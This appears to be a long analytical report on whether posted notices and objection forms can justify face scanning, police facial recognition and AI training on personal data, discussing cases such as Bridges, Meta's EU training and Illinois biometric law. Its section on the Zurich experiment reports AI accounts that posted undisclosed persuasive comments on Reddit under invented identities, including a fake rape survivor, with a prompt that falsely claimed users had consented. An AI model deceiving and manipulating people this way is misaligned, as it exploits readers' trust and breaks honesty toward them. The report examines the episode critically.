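New York City comes closest to making a sign sufficient. Since July 2021, a city law has required shops, restaurants and entertainment venues that collect customers' biometric data to post a clear and conspicuous sign near every customer entrance. The law doesn't require them to obtain consent or show that the scanning is necessary, but it forbids them to sell the data. Customers can sue over a missing sign, but must first give the business 30 days to put one up.

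The vague phrase "biometric identifier information" on the sign at Wegmans supermarkets comes from this law. A sign can therefore repeat the official wording without telling shoppers what the store scans.

A sign-only rule like New York's also lets businesses choose why they scan faces, without requiring a good reason. In 2022 the company that owns Madison Square Garden used face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it. The exception that Bunnings used would not have covered this, because it requires a suspicion of unlawful activity or serious misconduct, and suing a company is neither.

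Even a clear sign at a shop door does not make face scanning lawful in Illinois. Under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a private company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and must obtain a written release, which can be signed electronically, before it collects anything. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one.

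A club can follow this rule if it enrols members who want to get in by showing their faces. For a shop with a watchlist, the rule is close to a prohibition, because the shop would need a release from everyone who came in, and a banned shoplifter is unlikely to sign one. An Illinois store with the same problems as Bunnings could not avoid the requirement by proving how often customers had attacked its staff.

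Most American states have no law specifically on face scanning in shops. In those states, a sign may be voluntary and general consumer law may be the main restraint. In 2023 the FTC used its power against unfair practices to accuse the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC said staff had followed or searched some of them. The settlement bars Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The company had not told customers about the system, but a sign would not have made its matches more accurate. Pinsent Masons notes that Australia has no specific law on face recognition either, but its general privacy law still required Bunnings to justify the scanning.

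Erie County, in western New York, responded to Wegmans' use of face scanning with a ban. Where a ban applies, a sign is no defence and might even help to prove the violation. A ban makes most sense for supermarkets and other places "that people must go as part of daily life", as Kind puts it. However, a ban without exceptions would also apply to a shop whose staff face regular violence, even if its system deleted everyone else's data in milliseconds.

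| Rule | Example | What a sign achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | New York City | Meets the main condition for scanning |
| Notice, plus consent or an exception | Australia | Meets the duty to inform, if the wording is adequate |
| Written release | Illinois | Cannot replace a signature |
| No specific law | Most American states | Informs people, but doesn't excuse unfair treatment |
| Prohibition | Erie County | Gives no permission |

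A 2026 California lawsuit over face scanning at Disneyland concerns a place that people visit by choice. Its claims are allegations, and California has no law like the one in Illinois that requires a written release. Like a concert hall, a theme park can explain the scanning when it sells tickets and offer an ordinary entrance beside the one with cameras. Visitors who knew about both entrances and chose the one with cameras would have given much better evidence of agreement than anyone who walked into Bunnings.

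## Can a notice work where people cannot see it or cannot avoid the system?

Many systems capture or act on people who have no dealings with whoever runs them. A visitor to a theme park can read the booking page or choose a second entrance, but a courier delivering a parcel to a front door can do neither. Some people in the courier's position never see a notice, and others see one but can do very little about it.

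### Doorbells that recognise faces

Amazon's Ring and Google's Nest make video doorbells and security cameras for homes, and both brands offer a feature that recognises regular visitors. Ring's version can alert the owner that "Dad is at the door" rather than just "someone", according to the Russian technology site Ferra.ru in *На Amazon подали в суд за распознавание лиц в дверных звонках Ring* (2026). The owner has accepted the company's terms and turned the feature on. But Ring's feature can store the facial biometrics of anyone who enters the camera's view, according to Hale's *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (2026), and most of those people have not agreed to any terms.

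*Amazon Ring 'Familiar Faces' Facial Recognition Class Action* (Levine, 2026) describes a proposed class action filed against Amazon in 2026 over the face prints of passers-by. Virginia residents brought a similar suit against Google in June, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*, and two more followed in July. *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) explains that a federal judge in California combined the Google cases on 4 September and gave the plaintiffs until 19 October to file a joint complaint.

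One of the people suing Google says Nest cameras captured her face as she walked through neighbourhoods and visited homes. She says she had no notice or chance to opt out, and could not find out which cameras had scanned her. Her complaint alleges that Nest stores images of people's faces whether or not the owner knows them, and that Google does not disclose how long it keeps images of unfamiliar faces. Nobody has yet proved these allegations.

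Amazon asked the court in September to dismiss the case against it. According to Kimery's *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (2026), Amazon's two main arguments are that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that they cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise. Amazon had said earlier that it encrypts face data, doesn't share it, and deletes unidentified faces after 30 days. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026), a blog post relaying a CNET report, adds that both companies say the data is protected and stays on the device.

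None of these defences relies on the consent of passers-by. The argument about state laws may well succeed, since most American states have no biometric statute like Illinois's, but it would show only that the scanning is legal. Both companies have switched the features off in Illinois, where the law requires a written release that a doorbell has no practical way of getting from someone walking past. Switching them off there isn't an admission that they are unlawful elsewhere.

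Owners could reply that they have always been free to look out of the window and recognise their neighbours. A doorbell camera does something fairly similar if the face data stays on the device and nobody else can use it. The comparison fails if the company can link data from many doorbells, because no householder could follow a courier from street to street. A court would therefore need to know where the data goes, which a passer-by can't tell from looking at the camera.

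A sticker beside the doorbell would help a friend, who could ask the owner to turn the feature off, but it would do much less for a courier. Amazon, as quoted by SmarterArticles, says its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day, so a driver who objected would have to read many stickers and leave those parcels undelivered. Owners could easily ask regular visitors, whom the feature is meant to recognize, for permission before attaching names to their faces. Strangers are harder to protect, because the camera has to analyze a face before it can establish that there is no match. Deleting unmatched faces at once, as Bunnings did, would at least reduce the risk to them.

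European law is stricter with householders. The Court of Justice held in Ryneš (2014) that the exemption for purely household activities does not cover a home camera that also films the public street, so its owner has to inform people. If the camera also recognises faces, the owner has the same difficulty as the hotel in the EDPB's example that uses face recognition to identify VIPs.

### What a light on a pair of glasses means

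Camera glasses signal recording with a small light, which bystanders often miss or don't understand. If a woman on a train notices the light on the glasses of the man opposite and understands it, she can tell only that he is probably filming. She still doesn't know whether he will keep the video, whether he is streaming it to somebody else, or whether software is analysing it.

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built a system that identified strangers from video taken with Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The glasses streamed the video to a computer, which ran the faces through a face search engine and then used a language model and public records to find names, addresses and phone numbers. The students built the system as a warning and did not release it. The glasses had no face recognition, so even a manufacturer that described them accurately could not have told bystanders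 about this use.

People also rely on the light when it is off, taking that to mean the glasses are not recording. 404 Media reported in October 2025 that a hobbyist was charging $60 to disable the light on Meta's glasses. Someone who looks for the light would then feel safe while being recorded, and would be worse off than someone who had never heard of it and was wary of all such glasses.

Most phones film without showing an outward light, as defenders of the glasses can fairly point out, but a person filming with a phone usually has to hold it up, and other people recognise the gesture. Someone wearing camera glasses looks much the same whether or not they are recording, so the light has to warn people instead. At best, it warns them as well as a raised phone does, and people who see a stranger pointing a phone at them haven't agreed to be filmed. Those who neither turn away nor object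 may simply want to avoid an argument on a train.

Someone wearing a camera, unlike a shop with thousands of customers, can ask people whether they mind being recorded. This takes a few seconds with a friend at dinner, but the wearer can't ask everyone on a crowded pavement, and so needs a reason other than consent to film them.

### Signs around police cameras

Police in Britain use live facial recognition to look for people on a watchlist, including suspects, as they walk past a camera. They put up signs that are often more prominent than any in a shop. A trial by South Wales Police led to the first major court case. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the force announced each use on social media, put large notices on its vans and about 100 metres from the cameras, and handed out postcards. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces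 over some 50 deployments. The judges still thought it reasonable to suppose that a large number of the people scanned did not know it.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that he was one of them. He was in a busy Cardiff shopping street a few days before Christmas 2017 and came within six to ten feet of the van without having seen a sign. He knew where the van had been and on what day, but he could not prove that the system had scanned him, because it immediately deleted faces that matched nobody on the watchlist. Prompt deletion protects people's privacy, but it also removes the evidence they would need to complain. The High Court's *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019) records that the police could not check whether he had been scanned either, but accepted "for pragmatic reasons" that they had recorded him, so his case could go ahead. The people suing Amazon have had no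 such concession.

The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, counting in the police's favour that they had used the system "in an open and transparent way" (quoted by Inside Privacy). The Court of Appeal reversed the decision the following year. It found that officers had too much discretion because there was no clear guidance on where they could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist. The force had also not met its data protection duties or taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. New Law Journal reports that the judges still considered the use proportionate, because the impact on Bridges was minor and the potential benefits were great. More signs would not have fixed any of the failings the court found.

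London's Metropolitan Police adopted a policy in September 2024 that tried to answer these criticisms. It allows the cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations such as those at major events, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Two people challenged the policy: Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom police had stopped near London Bridge after the system mistook him for his brother, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. In April 2026 the High Court upheld the policy in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) because its rules on who, where and why were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

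The police did not need to show that anyone had consented to live facial recognition. According to Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, the claimants accepted that the police have the power to use it, and both sides accepted that it interferes with people's rights. If walking past a sign counted as consent, there would have been much less interference to justify. The power comes mainly from common law, which is law developed by judges, and police must also comply with statutes on data protection, human rights and equality. Immigration officers rely instead on implied powers under a 1971 Act. Immigration Enforcement's *IE LFR Legal Mandate* lists "Signage and Leaflets" separately from those powers, among its operating documents.

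Page notes that the court in the 2026 ruling did not consider whether the Met's use of the cameras was necessary, because the claimants had not raised the question, and that it declined to speculate about permanent cameras. Thompson intends to appeal. Bedlow wrote in *Local Government Lawyer* that Britain still had no Act of Parliament specifically on police face recognition in mid-2026. The government had consulted on a new legal framework over the winter, and its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* described the existing basis as a "patchwork".

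Live facial recognition cameras are becoming harder to avoid in London. The Metropolitan Police mounted some on street furniture in Croydon for a six-month trial. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that permanent cameras are due in December 2026 on Oxford Street, one of the city's busiest shopping streets. The campaign group Liberty (2026) objects to fixed cameras arriving "before we even have a law in place".

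### What the sign adds

Under national police guidance, people should see the signs before they reach the cameras, so that they have time to "exercise their right not to walk into the zone of recognition" (College of Policing, *Where*, 2022). This gives some people a choice about being scanned. A tourist on Oxford Street can turn into a side street and lose a minute or two, but a shop assistant who works beside the camera would have to find another job, or at least another way into work.

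A protester may be able to avoid the cameras only by missing the protest. Carlo has stayed away from protests and public events where police were using the system, so in her case the warning worked as intended and she gave up a political freedom as a result. In May 2026 the Met used the cameras at a protest for the first time, during an anti-immigration march in central London. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that the police had intelligence about a possible threat to public safety from someone attending. That might be a good reason to scan the crowd, but marchers who disagreed could not realistically hold their march elsewhere that afternoon. The Met's policy requires officers to consider whether the cameras will deter lawful protest. This protects marchers better than a sign does, because it can lead the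 police to decide against using the cameras.

A sign also keeps the operation from being secret. In Bridges's case, both sides agreed that the law on covert surveillance did not apply, because the police had used the system openly. British Transport Police, which polices the railways, counts its use as "overt" if the people affected can readily detect it (*Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy*, 2026). Taken literally, that standard is demanding, since the Court of Appeal accepted that the Cardiff deployments were overt while supposing that many people did not know they were being scanned.

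The railway police give notice with signs and a bright yellow camera mast, which blind passengers can't see. A loudspeaker announcement would reach them, but the force worries that people might think the whole station was under surveillance, or be unsure where the scanning zone was. It will discuss announcements with station operators case by case. The worry is reasonable, but an announcement that named the entrance and the hours would prevent most of the confusion.

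Warnings may also deter offenders, as the tribunal in the Bunnings case pointed out. A British government guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes a van outside a concert where police would normally have expected about 220 phone thefts but received no reports of any. The government chose this single example, and it can't show how much the van contributed, but thieves who saw the van may well have left.

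Signs make police scanning more open and easier to challenge, and they let some people avoid it. The authority to scan everyone else has to come from law, and the reasons have to justify scanning people who would have refused.

### AI accounts on a debating forum

Cameras are mostly used to watch people, but other systems are used to try to change their opinions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Users give a "delta" to any comment that succeeds, so deltas provided a ready measure of persuasion. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and nobody told readers that AI had written them.

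The researchers compared three approaches. In the first, a language model saw only the original post. In the second, it also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their posting history. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that the personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%. The figure for human commenters was about 3%.

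Some accounts used invented identities to support their arguments, including a male survivor of rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The model's instructions for inferring users' characteristics stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, though they had done neither.

The forum's moderators found out about the experiment when the researchers wrote to them afterward, and they told members on 26 April 2025. They said they would have refused permission if asked. Many members were angry, and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university formally warned the lead researcher. It initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers later decided not to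 publish.

In their defence, the researchers said labelling the comments would have made the study unfeasible. They had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and the forum's members had asked for arguments against their views. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but thought the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They had a point about realism, because people read a comment differently once they know that software wrote it, and anyone using AI to manipulate a forum in earnest will not label its comments.

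But the experiment could have used forum members who volunteered knowing that some replies over the next month would come from AI, without knowing which. Patients in drug trials similarly agree to take either a medicine or a placebo without being told which one they get. The volunteers might have been more suspicious than usual and might have differed from other members, so the results would have been somewhat less realistic. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on members who had not agreed.

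### Would a notice on the forum have been enough?

If the moderators had allowed a banner at the top of the page saying "Researchers may post AI-written comments here," it would have been a great improvement on what members were told. The forum's posted rules banned undisclosed AI comments, so members had reason to think they were arguing with people. The experiment broke that assurance and gave no warning.

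The banner would still not have told members that software was combing through years of their posts to guess their ethnicity and politics, which many of them would most want to know. Someone who expects AI comments would not necessarily expect that. The banner also would not have dealt with the invented survivor. People give personal testimony special weight because they believe somebody lived through it, and a member who replied with their own experience of assault would have been confiding in someone who did not exist. A general warning that some comments come from AI doesn't make a false story less deceptive to readers who can't tell which comments are AI-written.

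Refusing would have been easier than on Oxford Street, since nobody has to argue on Reddit. A member who disliked the banner could have stopped posting, though that would have meant leaving a community they might have belonged to for years. But the researchers could not have told which of the remaining members had agreed, as with shoppers who walk past a sign. A short invitation with a "yes" button would have identified the willing members, and the researchers could then have left everybody else alone.

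## Can a notice cover model training and other later uses?

A forum member who presses "yes" agrees only to the experiment the researchers have described, not to anything they think of later. Companies that train AI models often want to use data they collected for another reason years ago, and the notice people saw at the time may not have covered training.

### Why a notice at collection falls short

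Someone who posted a holiday photo on Facebook in 2012 could not have read about Llama, the family of language models that Facebook's owner, Meta, first released in 2023. Other companies may also use the photo. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes how Clearview AI collected billions of pictures from social media and other websites without telling the people in them, then used the pictures to build a face recognition tool that police forces widely adopted.

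Models can also infer facts that nobody disclosed. The American retailer Target used an algorithm to work out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. In a well-known story that Pistilli and Trevelin retell, a father complained that his teenage daughter was getting advertisements for baby products, then discovered that she was pregnant. A notice that Target kept purchase records would have been true, but it would hardly have warned her that they could reveal a pregnancy. Keeping her records out of the training data would not have prevented this either, because Target could still have applied a pattern learned from other customers to her purchases.

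In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) distinguish seven states of information in an AI system: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. They argue that older ways of governing data deal only with collected information, and most posted notices have the same limit.

The third difficulty is that data is hard to remove after training. Each example slightly adjusts a very large number of values in the model, so no separate part of it holds one person's posts. The model may still reproduce some of what it learned. Pesch (2025) points out in *AI hot mess* that researchers have extracted contact details and nearly verbatim text from several language models, including versions of Llama.

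Engineers can plan for data removal with a method called SISA, which divides the training data into groups and trains a separate part of the system on each. Deleting an item then means retraining only the part that used it, which would be about a twentieth of the work with 20 equal groups. But one person's data may be spread over all 20 groups, especially if other people have posted about them. A regulator can also require a company to delete the whole model, as the FTC did in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had developed face recognition with its users' pictures. Deletion is a realistic remedy for a small company's face matcher, but a regulator would be much more hesitant to order it for a model that millions of people use.

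### The "consent gap"

Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, conclude that people can agree to the initial use of their data for training but cannot meaningfully consent to everything a model may later produce from it. They call this the "consent gap" and trace it to three problems.

The scope problem is that nobody can foresee all the outputs. A voice actor might make recordings for a system that narrates audiobooks, and the same model could later imitate the actor endorsing a politician. The temporality problem is that people consent at one moment but cannot take that consent back in the same way once the model has learned from their data. The two researchers use "autonomy trap" to mean that people who agree to training may help build systems that later restrict their own choices, such as a lending model that puts them in a high-risk group.

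People can consent to something without foreseeing every result, so the argument about scope goes too far if it requires that foresight. Someone who lends a friend a car for the weekend has consented to the driving without knowing which roads the friend will take. Likewise, the actor who agreed to audiobooks understood the permission well enough. A company that uses the model for political advertisements has gone beyond that permission, and the actor needs a way to enforce the limit.

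Medical research is a harder test of the argument, because volunteers often agree to studies that nobody has designed yet. About 500,000 people joined UK Biobank, a British collection of health data and samples, between 2006 and 2010. They consented to health research in general, which ethicists call broad consent. Few people think their consent was worthless just because they could not have known about a particular study in 2026.

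Several safeguards make this acceptable. The permission covers only health-related research in the public interest. UK Biobank reviews applications before it releases data, and researchers must agree not to try to identify participants. People can withdraw without giving a reason. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, which sets ethical standards for health databases, also calls for an independent ethics committee to check whether the original consent is sufficient for a planned use. Volunteers therefore agree to let someone else examine each new purpose, so they don't have to predict the purposes themselves.

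These safeguards also partly address the temporality problem. A participant who leaves UK Biobank can stop further use of their data but can't erase it from finished studies. Consent can still be valid despite that limit if people know about it before they join. A company could say just as plainly that training is permanent, though it would still have to respect withdrawal as far as the GDPR requires.

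The autonomy trap is a good reason to regulate what lenders do with models, but consent to training offers little protection against it. A bank can use a model to score applicants whether or not it was trained on their records.

AI developers rarely offer anything like UK Biobank's safeguards when they train a general-purpose model. The model has no defined field of use, and no independent committee compares each new product with what people originally agreed to. A developer could copy the medical approach by, for example, restricting a model to transcribing speech and appointing outsiders to review any proposal to use it for something else. But UK Biobank's volunteers gave their unusually open-ended permission expressly, by signing a consent form, so their example doesn't support a company that posts a notice and treats silence as consent.

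### Meta's notice and objection form

Meta told its European users about AI training twice. In June 2024 it emailed them about a new privacy policy that would take effect on 26 June. Pesch writes that the option to object was so well hidden that content creators and news outlets published step-by-step guides to finding it. The campaign group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries. Meta postponed its plans after concerns from the Irish regulator, which supervises the company in the EU.

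On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train AI on public posts, comments, photos and videos, however old, from adults' accounts, along with people's interactions with its AI features. This time it sent notifications in its apps as well as emails. According to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide from Hamburg's data protection regulator (HmbBfDI), users could object through a form without giving a reason, and would receive a confirmation. They could also object after the start date, but this would affect only future training.

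The form protected some people much better than others, as the accounts by HmbBfDI and Pesch show.

| Material | Who could object? |
|---|---|
| Public posts on a person's own account | That person |
| A photo of someone on a friend's public account | Only the friend |
| Posts by institutions, such as schools | Nobody |
| Conversations with Meta's AI | Nobody, according to HmbBfDI in May 2025; the user, according to Meta's form that September |

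A person in a friend's photo could ask the friend to object or delete the picture, but would first have to know it was there. Meta had another form for people without accounts, which covered data from other sources such as the open internet. It required more details and supporting documents.

### The Cologne ruling

The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. Meta relied on legitimate interests rather than its users' consent, and the court dismissed the application on 23 May 2025.

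The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an AI assistant suited to regional customs. They were not convinced that artificial or anonymised data would work equally well. In weighing Meta's interest against its users' interests, they noted that the posts were already public and could be found through search engines. Meta had also taken steps to remove identifying details. Users could make their posts private or object, and the judges thought that about six weeks gave them long enough to decide.

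The court recognised some weaknesses in this protection. People could not object on behalf of a friend's account, and data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent. The judges also accepted that average users could hardly assess the technical questions involved, but said that anyone in doubt was free to object. That is sensible advice, but it means that Meta benefits when a doubtful user does nothing. If Meta had needed consent, it would have had to leave that user's posts out.

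The court was more cautious, holding that users could be expected to foresee AI training only for material they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. Other companies' copying of web data did not make such training foreseeable earlier. But the court dismissed the whole application, so Meta could use older posts too. The holiday photo from 2012 could go into the training data, even though its owner had no reason to expect this when posting it.

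Posts can also contain sensitive information, such as a person's health or religion. As heise's *Cologne ruling* reports, the court thought that users who put such facts about themselves in public posts must know that anyone can see them. The judges believed, though without being entirely sure, that the legal ban on using such facts about someone else applied only once that person asked for their removal. This seems weak protection for people who may not know the post exists. Malta's regulator was more doubtful about the change of purpose. IDPC's *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* called reusing social posts for training "a substantial shift" that might not ordinarily be compatible with people's reasons for sharing them.

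The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing. Pesch, who teaches data protection law, considers the reasoning "fundamentally flawed", partly because the judgment doesn't mention Llama or the many things people can do with a general-purpose model. Without knowing what a model is for, a court cannot easily assess the risks to the people in its training data. Citing two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the consumer organisation's side, Pesch also reports that the Hamburg regulator announced in the courtroom that it would take urgent action against Meta. The regulator dropped the plan after the judgment to keep the European position consistent.

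The Cologne court did a quick review and decided only what was more likely than not. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected another emergency application, from the Dutch foundation SOMI, because it thought SOMI had waited too long. That court did not rule on whether the training was lawful.

### Not objecting is different from agreeing

heise's *Urgent decision* puts the rule simply: anyone who did not want Meta to use their data had to object expressly. Those who stayed silent included people who were happy to help and people who had never opened the email. Meta could treat them alike because its lawful basis did not depend on what they thought. Planet49, by contrast, lost because it had claimed that its users consented.

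Meta's scheme does quite well by Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, at least for users who read the message. They knew when training would begin, the form was easy to use, and they could object without losing their accounts or access to Meta's chatbot. The scheme is weakest on awareness, because Simmons requires people to know that the situation calls for their consent, and Meta was announcing a decision that it believed didn't require their consent. A user who read the email carefully and did nothing may still have agreed in a moral sense, but Meta cannot tell which users did.

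Barczentewicz defends the scheme in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, arguing that an unconditional, well-publicised right to object before training starts is arguably more than the GDPR requires, and that if even this were insufficient, nobody could train AI models in the EU. Barczentewicz adds that relying on consent would not solve the problem of removal, because people who withdrew consent would still expect Meta to take their data out of the model. The point about removal is strong, but the claim that nobody could train models overlooks the option of using data only from people who say yes. Meta would then have much less data, probably from an unrepresentative group. That disadvantage is relevant to whether training without consent is necessary, but it doesn't show that silent users agreed.

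Despite the criticism, Pesch thinks Meta gave its users more control than its rivals did. X users learned mainly from a viral post that the AI company xAI was training its Grok model on their tweets by default. LinkedIn reportedly began training on user data before updating its privacy policy.

### The European board's opinion and the proposed amendments

The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for guidance after Meta's first attempt. In a December 2024 opinion, the board accepted that legitimate interests can justify model training, provided the company passes the usual test in the particular case. The board judges what people could expect by considering factors such as whether the data was public, how people were connected to the company, and what privacy settings they had.

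The opinion also states that fulfilling the duty to inform people is not enough in itself to show that they could reasonably expect a use, which fits the board's view of camera signs. This position is hard to reconcile with the Cologne court's view that users had to expect training from the time of Meta's June 2024 announcement, although the court could point to other relevant facts, such as the posts being public.

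The board also declined to assume that a trained model is anonymous. A developer has to show that people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it. If the training was unlawful and the model still contains personal data, later uses of the model may also be unlawful.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing part of this into the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. A new article would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or people's interests outweigh the company's. Companies would have to give people extra information and an unconditional right to object. At present, companies can refuse an objection if they have compelling reasons. Another amendment would let sensitive data stay in a training set if it remained despite efforts to keep it out and removing it would take disproportionate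 effort. The company would then have to stop the data from appearing in the model's outputs.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes law. It would give companies more certainty about training without consent and strengthen the right to object, but silence would still not count as consent.

### Rewriting the terms in America

American companies generally don't need a lawful basis to train on their customers' data, so whether they may do so depends largely on what they have promised. The FTC warned in a February 2024 blog post that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it adopted looser data practices, such as AI training, and told customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy.

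The FTC applied this principle before the AI boom, in a 2004 settlement with Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' information without their consent. It then rented out data it had already collected, including details about children, and rewrote its policy to permit this. The settlement barred it from applying such changes to old data unless customers opted in.

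Suppose a photo storage service has promised to use pictures only for storage and printing. If it clearly announces that it will train AI on future uploads, customers can take their new pictures elsewhere. But customers relied on the old promise when they handed over the pictures it already holds, so the service should ask their permission before training on those, and a banner they can ignore is not enough.

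The FTC's warning is less useful when the original terms were vague. A service that has always reserved the right to use pictures "to improve our products" may be able to start training a model on them without changing its terms. Its customers are no better informed than the first service's, but they can't complain that it broke a promise.

### People in other people's photos

A lawsuit filed in Chicago on 4 September 2026 alleges that Meta used people's Facebook and Instagram photos to train its image generators, Emu and Muse Image, and to develop NameTag, an unreleased face recognition feature for its smart glasses. The plaintiffs are two fathers, one from Illinois and one from California, and their children (AV Club, *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*). According to a statement from their lawyers, *Wexler Boley & Elgersma LLP Files Lawsuit Accusing Meta* (PR Newswire,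 2026), Meta also extracted and stored biometric templates from the photos without the written notice and consent that Illinois law requires.

Meta calls these allegations "without merit" and says it has been transparent about how it uses people's information to build AI. Even if that is true, it shows only that Meta told people. The proposed class covers anyone whose image somebody uploaded, including a child in a relative's picture who has never had an account. The relative's acceptance of Meta's terms is not the child's consent, and the child is unlikely to have read about Meta's AI.

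Meta's legal defence may not address consent. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, which appears to describe the same case, reports that Meta has asked the judge to dismiss it. Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their photos, and that it is exempt from the Illinois law because it has a financial services subsidiary. The first argument shows how hard it is for people to challenge training when only the developer knows what went into the model.

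In a separate suit over Meta's glasses, the plaintiffs argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data" (amended complaint of 31 August 2026, quoted in Hong, 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*). They allege that Meta used recordings for AI training and let contractors abroad view them. Meta disputes the claims. If the allegations are true, the plaintiffs have a strong argument, because a person who lets a friend film them at a party has agreed to much less than that.

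### India's stricter rule and its large exception

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no equivalent of legitimate interests. A company needs consent unless its purpose is on a fairly short list of "legitimate uses", such as responding to a medical emergency or complying with a court order. The person must give specific consent by a clear affirmative action, after a notice that describes the data and the purpose. Under rules the government issued in November 2025, these duties were to take effect 18 months later.

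One legitimate use, which is a little like implied consent, applies when people volunteer their data for a stated purpose and don't object. In the Act's own example, a customer gives a pharmacy her details and asks it to send a receipt, and the pharmacy may use them for that purpose. If it later wanted to train a model on its customers' purchases, it would generally have to ask them first.

Meta's European approach would therefore fail in India for most private data, since a company could not announce a new purpose and then use the data of everyone who hadn't filled in an objection form. But the Act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. The Act's example is someone who blogs about her views on social media. An AI developer could train on her public posts without her consent and, under this Act, without offering her the right to object that Europeans have.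 If she posts a photo of a friend, the exception doesn't cover his data because he didn't make it public himself, so a developer would still need a legal basis for using it.

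## What can justify the use of data when a notice cannot?

A developer who wants to train a model on a photo of somebody's friend needs a justification that doesn't depend on the friend's silence, and so does a shop that wants to use data about customers who walked past its sign. Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning notice and consent "in droves", but they disagree about what should replace it.

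*Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) compares fields of American law in which consent works badly, from plea bargaining to data privacy. Lawmakers can accept weak consent, replace consent with rules, or set stricter conditions for consent. Accepting weak consent lets transactions proceed but gives up much of what made consent valuable. Rules may protect people better, but they override the wishes of those who would gladly exchange their data for a free service. Stricter conditions, such as the GDPR's, have had limited success.

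In their view, the choice should depend on why consent matters in a given field. Sexual intimacy is unacceptable without consent, and contract law would be unrecognisable without it. In data privacy, people often value consent mainly as a means of protection, and if it regularly fails to protect them, there is little reason to keep relying on it. Someone who cares about controlling their own data, whether or not anyone would harm them, could fairly object that this view leaves out what they value, though posted notices rarely give them that control either.

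Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, would keep consent but require companies to have reliable evidence that each person understood the important terms, much as online training courses test their participants. This could work on a sign-up screen, although the parents who failed a quiz on a children's app suggest that many people would not pass. It would not work for a courier who walks up to a stranger's doorbell camera.

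### Solove's murky consent

Solove thinks attempts to perfect privacy consent are futile and can backfire, because a company with a record of everybody's clicks may feel entitled to do more with their data. He proposes that the law treat most privacy consent, including most clicks on "I agree", as "murky consent". Murky consent would give organisations only a weak licence to use data and would subject them to four duties. The table applies these duties to an imaginary supermarket loyalty app that records what customers buy.

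| Duty | What it requires | In the loyalty app |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain consent appropriately | Stronger methods for riskier uses, and no trickery | A notice may be enough for coffee coupons, but not for working out who is pregnant |
| Avoid thwarting reasonable expectations | Use data only in ways people could reasonably expect | No selling of shopping records to insurers |
| Loyalty | Put people's interests before the organisation's | No clause that makes customers give up their right to sue |
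| Avoid unreasonable risk | No unreasonable risk of harm to individuals or society | No storing of sensitive records for years for a trivial benefit |

The duty about expectations would prevent companies from using a common tactic, which is to add a line to a privacy notice to justify training AI on data collected for something else. If people would not reasonably expect the training, the company would need their actual consent or another justification. The duty about risk is more flexible, because a high risk can be reasonable if the benefit is large enough. For example, people may consent to become firefighters, but not to buy dangerously flammable products.

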